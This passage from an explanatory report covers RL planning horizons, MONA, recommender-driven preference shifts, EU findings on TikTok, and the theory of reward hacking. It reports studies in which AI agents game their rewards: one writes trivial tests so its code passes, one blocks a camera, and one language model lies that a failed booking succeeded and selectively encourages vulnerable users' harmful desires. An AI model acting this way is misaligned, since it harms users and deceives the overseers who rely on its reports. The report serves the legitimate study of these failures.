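where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a written rule, but must not base the judgment on what actually happens after the action. The formula looks like the earlier trick of giving a one-video recommender the predicted viewing for the rest of the evening. The difference is that the recommender's forecast came from results, so it would favor any strategy that produced more viewing, including one nobody understood. MONA's approval favors only plans that look good to the overseer in advance.

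Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes how MONA changes the agent's incentives, using a diagram of the decision process in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximizing. In ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they run only through the action's immediate result, the reward for that result, and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a hack that increases later rewards, but it has an incentive to fool the overseer now.

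For the test-writing experiment, the researchers used 1,149 short programming problems, 649 to train Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and 500 to evaluate it. The model first wrote ten tests, and a second copy of Gemini scored whether each test was valid and correct but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model then wrote code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 for each character. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model in the prompts that it was a bad programmer.

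After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. The model's code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. It was 8 characters shorter than a correct answer using Python's sorting function, so its penalty was 0.016 smaller. The MONA model's tests and code were scored the same way, but the reward for the code did not influence how it learned to write tests. Across ten training runs with each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

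The blocked-camera experiment used a much simpler world, usually a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the box that had been blocking the camera. If the intended route took 10 steps and the hack took 20, the return would be 0.90 for the intended route and 1.80 for the hack.

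With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good performance without the hack. In another test, training with MONA stopped an agent that had always blocked the camera from doing so. When they made the hack harder by requiring two or three boxes to block the view, longer horizons were safe.

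The test-writing result is more convincing than the camera result because its approval was crude and ignored test coverage. In the camera experiment, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved perfectly, which designers of a new system wouldn't have. The researchers knew about the hacks in both experiments. In a separate auction experiment with two competing agents, MONA and ordinary RL ended up with the same bidding behavior, so it showed no benefit from MONA. The team published the grid-world code, so others can repeat that part, but kept some details of the language-model training proprietary.

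Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Their example is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider it adequate to monitor for hacks and fix them.

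A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less reward or less hacking. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91 because a tempting second step leads to a bad third one. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first part of a hack by accident if that part brings a high immediate reward. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for such hacks, but because it can happen, they can't prove that MONA rules out these hacks.

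The designer also has to decide what counts as one step. In the test-writing task, a step was a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens. If the designer had counted the tests and the code together as one step, the cheating would have been a single-step hack, and MONA would not have prevented it. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

That advice would require a lot of oversight for agents that work through long tasks. If the only reward comes at the end, as in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, every earlier action can help to earn it. With MONA, an overseer would have to judge each action before seeing how the task turned out. A training run with the 5,639 programming tasks and 16 attempts per task described in *Explore More, Drift Less* would need about 4.5 million judgments if each attempt took 50 turns.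 Developers would probably have to have another model make most of those judgments, and the agent could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes one step at a time.

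## Does a longer horizon give a system a reason to change its users?

In a recommender system, an agent can increase its future rewards mainly by influencing its users. A viewer who likes hour-long political rants may watch more than one who likes a mix of short clips, so an agent whose horizon includes next month's viewing could gain by giving more viewers a taste for rants. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) credits this concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and several groups have tested it in simulations.

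The argument has four premises. Recommendations have to change what people like, and some tastes have to produce more engagement than others. The agent has to count that later engagement when it chooses what to show today, which requires a long enough planning horizon. Finally, training has to be good enough to find the sequence of recommendations that changes the user. If all four premises hold, the agent will shift its users' preferences whenever the later gain in engagement exceeds the engagement lost in the meantime, even though no one gave it that goal.

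Suppose the video app earns 5 minutes of viewing a day by serving a user's present tastes. It could instead spend three days pushing a genre the user doesn't care for, at 2 minutes a day, and then earn 8 minutes a day once the user has acquired the taste. The two returns are

$$G_{\text{serve}} = \frac{5}{1-\gamma} \qquad\qquad G_{\text{shift}} = \frac{2+6\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}$$

Shifting is worth more than serving when γ³ is greater than 1/2, or γ is above about 0.79. With γ = 0.7, serving is worth 16.7 minutes and shifting is worth 13.5. With γ = 0.9, serving is worth 50 minutes and shifting is worth 63.7.

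A far-sighted agent could still do better by leaving the user alone. If a quarter of users quit after the three dull days, shifting is worth only 49 minutes with γ = 0.9, slightly less than serving. The agent also has to discover the shifting strategy. If it tries the new genre for one day and then goes back, it may see only a loss of 3 minutes.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes what would raise an agent's score from what the agent does. An incentive is present if a behavior would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. The arithmetic for the video app shows only that an incentive can be present.

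### Do recommendations change what people like?

In theory, a recommender can change tastes without planning anything. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1. How much the user likes an item is the product $p^\top q$, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation the user's arrow moves:

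$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the user's taste, $q_t$ is the recommended item, and η sets how impressionable the user is. The updated taste vector is rescaled to length 1. In this model, users' tastes move toward items they already like and away from items they dislike. With η = 0.1, a user's liking for an item rises from 0.5 to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. A recommender that optimized only for the next click would get rising ratings from repeating the item and have no incentive to stop.

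In the same model, shifting a user's tastes raises the platform's score only when its library has no perfect match for the original tastes. The highest possible score is 1, and a platform with a perfect match would score 1 from the start. Dean and Morgenstern also show how to choose a mix of items that leaves a known user's preferences almost unchanged, if the library is varied enough.

Whether real people behave like this is an empirical question that is hard to settle. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, cite experiments in which changes to content affected people's behavior, moods, beliefs and preferences. But they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

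Large experiments on real platforms mostly measure what people consume. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one on about 900,000 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries. Some got podcast recommendations based on their listening history and others got the most popular podcasts. Personalization made podcast listening more diverse across the platform as a whole. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations change what people listen to, but not that they change people's tastes, because someone can play a different podcast simply because it was on the screen.

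Even a change in viewing that outlasts an experiment may come from a change in the recommender rather than in the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary campaign that showed people more of one category of content. The effect lasted, and the paper attributes this to the recommender learning from the new data. Before the campaign, the system had rarely shown the category to some users, so it had little evidence that they liked it. Afterward it had that evidence and kept showing them the category. Someone who saw only the viewing records could easily conclude that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

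### What did far-sighted recommenders do to simulated users?

Carroll and colleagues used a simulation so that they could see users' preferences directly. Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, and nearly all users started close to 130°. At each step the recommender offered a selection of items, the user chose one, and the user's preference then moved a little toward whatever preference would be convenient given the content they had come to expect. The researchers made users with preferences around 80° and 270° choose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy, so a recommender could get more reward by moving users to those regions.

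A real company can't see its users' preferences, so the team also built a model to infer them and trained it on 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each. The model predicted a user's next preference from what the user had been offered and had chosen, and the researchers checked the prediction against the user's next choice. The model could also forecast how users would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed, by repeating this prediction step.

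To judge whether a change in users' preferences was bad, the team defined two "safe shifts", changes they were willing to trust. The first was no change from the user's initial preferences. The second, which they called natural, was the change that would occur with random recommendations. They then asked how much users would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had followed each safe shift instead.

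| Policy | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The totals differ slightly from the sums of the columns because of rounding. The RL policy's total was 35% below the short-sighted policy's, which was 40% below the penalized RL policy's. On engagement alone, however, the RL policy led by 31%. It gathered users in one small region of the circle, where they chose items that they would earlier have valued at about nothing.

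The short-sighted policy also pushed users toward that region, but less strongly. The simulation is therefore evidence that a long horizon makes preference shifts worse and that a short horizon does not prevent them.

The penalized policy's success is less impressive than the percentage suggests. Its training objective gave equal weight to the three scores in the table, so it should do well on their total. Engagement was also 30% lower than under the RL policy, a loss that the paper calls slight but that few companies would consider small. With the penalty in place, the far-sighted policy did better than the short-sighted one, which is a more interesting result. A long horizon helped the agent pursue whatever the reward measured, including avoiding the behavior that the penalty discouraged.

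Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that not every real setting has this property. Their use of a random feed as the natural standard is also debatable, since a random feed still influences people. The learned preference model overestimated the worst policy, an unpenalized RL recommender trained in simulation. It estimated a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, although it still ranked that recommender below the penalized one.

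Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for a strategy they call user tampering. They represent the recommendation problem as a causal diagram, in which one variable stands for the opinions and interests that the platform can't observe. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their histories look identical to the platform, but they will react differently to an article about federal politics.

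User tampering is learnable if the agent can raise its later reward by changing that hidden variable. An agent exploits it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition separates manipulation from ordinary side effects better than a measure of drift does. But it would be very hard to apply to a deployed system, because nobody can retrain a platform's recommender on people whom its recommendations never affect.

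Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strong left to strong right. An agent recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

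For the strong-left user, 30 left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks if nothing changed. If the agent could raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to the 75% limit by first showing right-wing articles, it could use up to 16 recommendations to do so and still get more clicks overall. The trained agent learned to do this with both left-wing and right-wing users. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to work out which side the user was on, then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, and in the second half showed articles from the user's own side. It did not try this on the centrist user, whom it had no way to polarize. The strategy also appeared with simulated users that the agent had not met in training.

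A crude rule earned about as many clicks as the agent. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. The agent therefore gained little by polarizing users, yet it learned to do so in repeated training runs. Even if manipulation brings little benefit, a company couldn't rely on that to keep its system from learning to manipulate.

Both groups designed their simulated users to be changeable, so the results don't measure how easily real people change. They show what an RL agent does when it can change its users. Real users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. Under some conditions, these users prefer a platform that adapts its policy to them, even though they consume less content, so the platform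 would have to accept lower engagement to keep them happy.

### Is a one-step horizon enough to prevent it?

Krueger and colleagues found that the way engineers train an agent can give it a reason to change its users even when γ = 0. An agent with this setting gives no weight to future rewards, so it should otherwise have no reason to change anyone.

Their test was a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point at the next step, so it increases total discounted reward for any γ above 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, and those trained with a standard method almost always did.

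The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. In this game, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the copying favored cooperators even though each learner's own updates ignored the future. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

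Another common algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any copying. In three of five runs with γ = 0, it settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it often received the reward for having cooperated one step earlier and credited that reward to its current action.

Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same process could select for recommenders that shift users' tastes. A company might train one-step recommenders, compare them in month-long trials, and keep whichever brings in the most viewing. It could still truthfully describe every model it trained as short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it has the same structure as the one they did test.

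They did test a simulated news site, where a small network predicted which type of article each user would click on. Showing a topic always increased the user's interest in it, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Adding population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy exceeded about 60%, so a weak system might have passed an early safety check. The network was a supervised model rather than an RL agent, which supports Gilbert and colleagues' decision to include such systems in their analysis.

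To remedy this, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that if a learner invested in one copy, another learner would get the benefits. This mostly worked in the game but not on the news site. They also point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving the system an incentive to preserve them. A system rewarded for keeping preferences fixed would have a reason to hide a good argument from someone who might be persuaded by it.

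Language models trained on ratings from their own users can do harm with very short horizons too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds of training. For example, it told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had returned an error, because users who heard about the error gave worse ratings.

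One of the four settings resembles the choice between serving users and changing them. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to get a better rating one turn later by leaving out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

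Their most worrying result came from a therapy setting in which they made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful desires. The model learned to recognize such users from their background and encouraged their harmful desires, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and flattery showed no difference between this model and the original. An average over all users would miss this kind of harm in a recommender as well.

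When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to persuade users not to book. They also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable that this result is weak evidence about what a better long-horizon method would do. They ran no experiments with real users.

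Gilbert and colleagues considered contextual bandits safer because they can't plan a manipulation over a long period. That is still a reasonable expectation for deliberate, multi-step strategies like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment, but it doesn't cover a system that exploits weaknesses people already have or changes their tastes just by repeating whatever worked last time.

### Which platforms have used RL for long-term engagement?

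The clearest public case is Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe an RL system whose objective is retention, meaning whether users come back to the app. They chose RL because it is designed to maximize long-term performance, but they had to adapt it because the reward arrives late and depends on many things besides the videos. The company launched the system fully in its app and reported consistent gains in retention and daily users. These gains are averages, so they could reflect a large effect on a few people and none on the rest, the pattern Williams and colleagues found in their chatbot.

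This report has only secondhand evidence about YouTube and Meta. Carroll and colleagues write that work at both on RL for recommendation significantly improved real-world performance, and Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook had begun integrating RL-based systems into its platform. Neither paper establishes how far ahead those systems planned. The Spotify experiment compared personalized podcasts with popular ones, so it doesn't show that Spotify used RL or a long horizon.

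Other teams have sought long-term gains without the difficulties of long-horizon RL. *RecoMind* (2025) calls the move from supervised learning to RL costly and risky for an established platform, and aims at satisfaction within a single session. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), apparently from Pinterest, rewards the recommender for what users do soon after a recommendation, as a proxy for later retention. Its signals include negative reactions and how deeply people follow a chain of related posts, which the paper calls a "rabbit hole". In long-running tests, both engagement and retention rose.

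A reward can include long-term effects even if the system plans only a short way ahead. For example, the reward for a single video could include a forecast of how much the user will watch that evening.

Retention is also hard to interpret. Users may come back because they enjoy the app, because they have formed a habit they regret, or because the app has changed what they enjoy. A satisfaction survey would help identify regret, but users whose tastes the app had changed might report being satisfied.

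A field experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. A platform would randomly assign users to recommenders with the same reward but different horizons, periodically ask the users about their well-being and how they want to spend their time, and then give everyone the same feed for several weeks. If the groups still chose different things from the same feed, that would probably mean the recommenders had changed the users, not just the system's estimates of them. No platform appears to have published such an experiment.

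Companies run related tests internally. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok made changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. Comparing that group with other users could reveal a lot about the feed's effects, but the case also shows why experiments on vulnerable people need outside oversight.

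### What has the European Commission found?

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, has made the most detailed official allegations against deployed recommenders. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings about the design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. The companies can contest these findings before any final decision.

The European Commission's notice *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on February 6, concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. According to the Commission, TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm users and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. The Commission drew on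 TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, published research and interviews with experts. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

In July the Commission made similar findings about Meta. The findings focused on infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook, and on Meta's failure to do enough about the risks to users' mental health, including children's, according to *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026).

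The findings of November 6 deal with TikTok's recommender itself. The European Commission's notice *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, concentrating on legal videos that broke none of TikTok's rules. Officials said such videos could seem harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (Euronews, 2026).

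If the Commission confirms its findings, they will be strong evidence that a recommender driven by engagement can harm vulnerable people, but they won't show that a long planning horizon was responsible. Neither TikTok notice mentions reinforcement learning or how far ahead the system plans, and one official told journalists that the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". A system that predicts only the next view could produce the loop the investigators describe, and so could the repeated recommendations in Dean and Morgenstern's model.

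The Commission's proposed remedy doesn't depend on the horizon either. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. That would change what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. Cutting the horizon to a single video, by contrast, could leave the rabbit holes in place.

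## Why do agents exploit the reward as written?

The Commission's remedy for TikTok involves two signals, watch time and users' stated wishes. Both are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that designers use because nobody can measure the real goal directly. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of driving. Nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, but everyone agrees that a car shouldn't hit things, so designers can at least reward a car for avoiding accidents. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that healthcare, unlike games, has no natural reward signals, and that the difficulty of designing rewards is the main obstacle to using RL for clinical decisions.

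Designers also add intermediate rewards, as they do for coding agents, because success can be too rare to learn from. Gilbert and colleagues compare a car that earns a reward only at the end of a trip to a student whose only graded work is the final exam. Rewarding progress makes learning much easier, but training increases the total reward, whether it comes from progress or from arriving.

### Two ways to fail a maze

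The white paper illustrates the problem with a maze in which the reward at each step is

$$r(s_t,a_t) = -\lVert \vec{x}_t - \vec{x}_d \rVert^2$$

Here $\vec{x}_t$ is the agent's position and $\vec{x}_d$ is the exit. The agent gets −25 when it is 5 meters from the exit, −1 when it is 1 meter away, and 0 when it arrives. The designer wants the agent to find its way through the maze, but it learns to go around the outside. The formula has no term for the route, so a quick trip around the maze can score better than a slow trip through it. Going around is a failure only if the designer wanted an agent that can solve mazes, and would be fine for a delivery robot.

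The same formula can also keep an agent from reaching the exit. Suppose the agent is in a dead end, 1 meter from the exit but separated from it by a thin wall. To get out, it has to walk until it is 5 meters from the exit, go around the end of the wall, and come back. If it moves 1 meter per step, the penalties are 4, 9, 16, 25, 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 84. The penalty for standing still is 1 per step, so if the episode lasts fewer than 84 steps, the agent gets a smaller total penalty by staying at the wall.

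Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, the total penalty is 10 for staying and about 62 for leaving, so the agent stays. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 for staying and about 81 for leaving, so the agent leaves. A longer planning horizon therefore gets it out of the dead end, but doesn't stop it from going around the maze.

A constraint, or hard limit, against leaving the maze would stop the agent from going around, but it wouldn't stop the agent from standing at the wall. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward.

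### Adding hints without changing the goal

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide an agent toward a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a bicycle on a short track to show how this can go wrong. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn unlimited reward by repeating these two moves and never reaching the goal.

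In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

A designer can look for such problems with an ablation study, which Gilbert and colleagues describe as removing parts of the reward and observing how the learned behavior changes. Removing the 3-point bonus would quickly show that it causes the circling. But ablation can mislead when two terms overlap. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs. Removing either penalty might change little because the other still discourages crashes, and the designer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Ablation also can't reveal a term the designer forgot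 to include.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe to add. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For every move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent gets its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reason is that the hints cancel along any path:

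$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

With γ below 1, the first term on the right shrinks toward zero as the path gets longer. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. On the bicycle track, potentials that rise by 3 at each position add 3 points for a move forward and subtract 3 for a move back. An agent that goes forward and back then loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added any hints.

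In the maze, the designer could replace the original reward with a prize for reaching the exit and use minus the squared distance as the potential. From the dead end, the discounted hints then add up to 1 whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9, standing still earns a reward of 0.1 per step, which adds up to 1 over unlimited time. Going around the wall brings negative hints and then positive ones, which also add up to 1. The agent does better by leaving because only leaving earns the prize.

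Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. But their theorem guarantees only that the hints do no harm, so if the prize is for reaching the exit by any route, the agent will still go around the maze. If training cuts every episode off at a fixed step, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ may not be close to zero, and the hints can then change which policy is best. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested this kind of shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, although the size of the added rewards mattered much less.

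### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving an agent's proxy score could make it worse at the real task. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

$J_1$ is a policy's expected return under the proxy reward, and $J_2$ is its expected return under the true reward. An agent that switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ does better on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

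Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic above the other two rooms together, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the missing kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy includes.

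That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 1 to 0.9, but the second is worth more to the owner, 1.9 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Each reward is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies, and unless the two directions match, some small change in the policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. The problem remains even if the agent is limited to policies that are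 close to the best under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

For any finite list of policies, however, they proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line. The same paper extends the theory to simulators, which the four-part typology leaves out. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy is better than another in the simulator but worse in reality, and proves that this is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies.

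A single badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict". They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which compares the agent with a reference policy, such as the system before RL training. If the proxy was reasonable to begin with, reward hacking occurs when maximizing it leaves the agent with less true reward than the reference policy. This definition makes some guarantees possible. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. A company would probably also care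 more about this test, because it shows whether training made the system worse.

The theorem also applies to rewards learned from people. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. More data may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions can fit people's demonstrations or preferences equally well, even with unlimited data.

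Singha tried to limit the damage by giving rewards less weight where the agent's own value estimates disagree or where annotators disagree. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots. But the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where there is most disagreement. If all the annotators liked flattery, for example, they would agree in rewarding it, and the method would not correct the mistake.

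### What happens as agents become more capable?

The theorems don't show how often a flawed proxy does harm in practice. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's COVID restrictions, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the intended reward.

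The proxy rewards were wrong in three ways. Some included the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commute time. One measured speed only near where cars merge. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

The clearest case involved cars merging from a ramp onto a highway. An RL policy controlled the automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Policies with small neural networks let the automated cars merge, which slowed the others slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp and kept them there.

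Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is stopped on the ramp. If it merges and all eleven travel at 20 meters per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays stopped on the ramp, the other ten can travel at 24, and the average is 21.8, even though the eleventh car never reaches its destination.

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. A company that tested only smaller models would have had little warning. In Riverraid, longer training also reduced the true score, after improving it at first. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward too, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

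These results are good evidence that more capable agents can find worse strategies, but not that they always do. Three of the five harmful cases came from the traffic simulator, and the other two depend on debatable ideas of the true goal. The larger insulin model kept the patient safer but cost more than the smaller one, which Pan and colleagues counted as a failure from the point of view of a patient who couldn't afford it. They priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so one prevented visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Many patients would pay more for safer treatment. With one of the Riverraid proxies, larger networks also did better on the true score, although some agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level while the game kept running.

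Designers also can't show that a proxy is safe by checking that it correlates with the goal. In most of the environments, the two rewards were still positively correlated while the agent was exploiting the proxy.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They measured how often a detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing would score 50%. On the merging task with the average-speed proxy, three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. Each scored below 60% on at least one task.

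*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a system that caught 82% of the reward hacking in 2,156 episodes labeled by experts, though 22% of its alarms were false. Two of its six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which designers often can't measure. Shihab and colleagues also reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but found the trade-offs harder to manage in realistic settings.

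When designers can measure part of the true objective, a simpler method is to record it without rewarding it. On the merging task, a chart of commute times would have exposed the stopped cars immediately. Gilbert and colleagues recommend documenting such measurements of behavior outside the reward. The measurements work best if designers don't also use them to choose which agent to keep. A team that trains fifty agents and keeps the one with the best commute times is partly optimizing for commute time. Selection had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, where copying the best learners gave short-sighted agents a reason to cooperate.

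### A driving reward puts a price on crashes

Suppose a designer gives a car 1 point per kilometer and −100 points per collision. If the car has $p$ collisions per kilometer on average, its expected reward per kilometer is

$$1 - 100p$$

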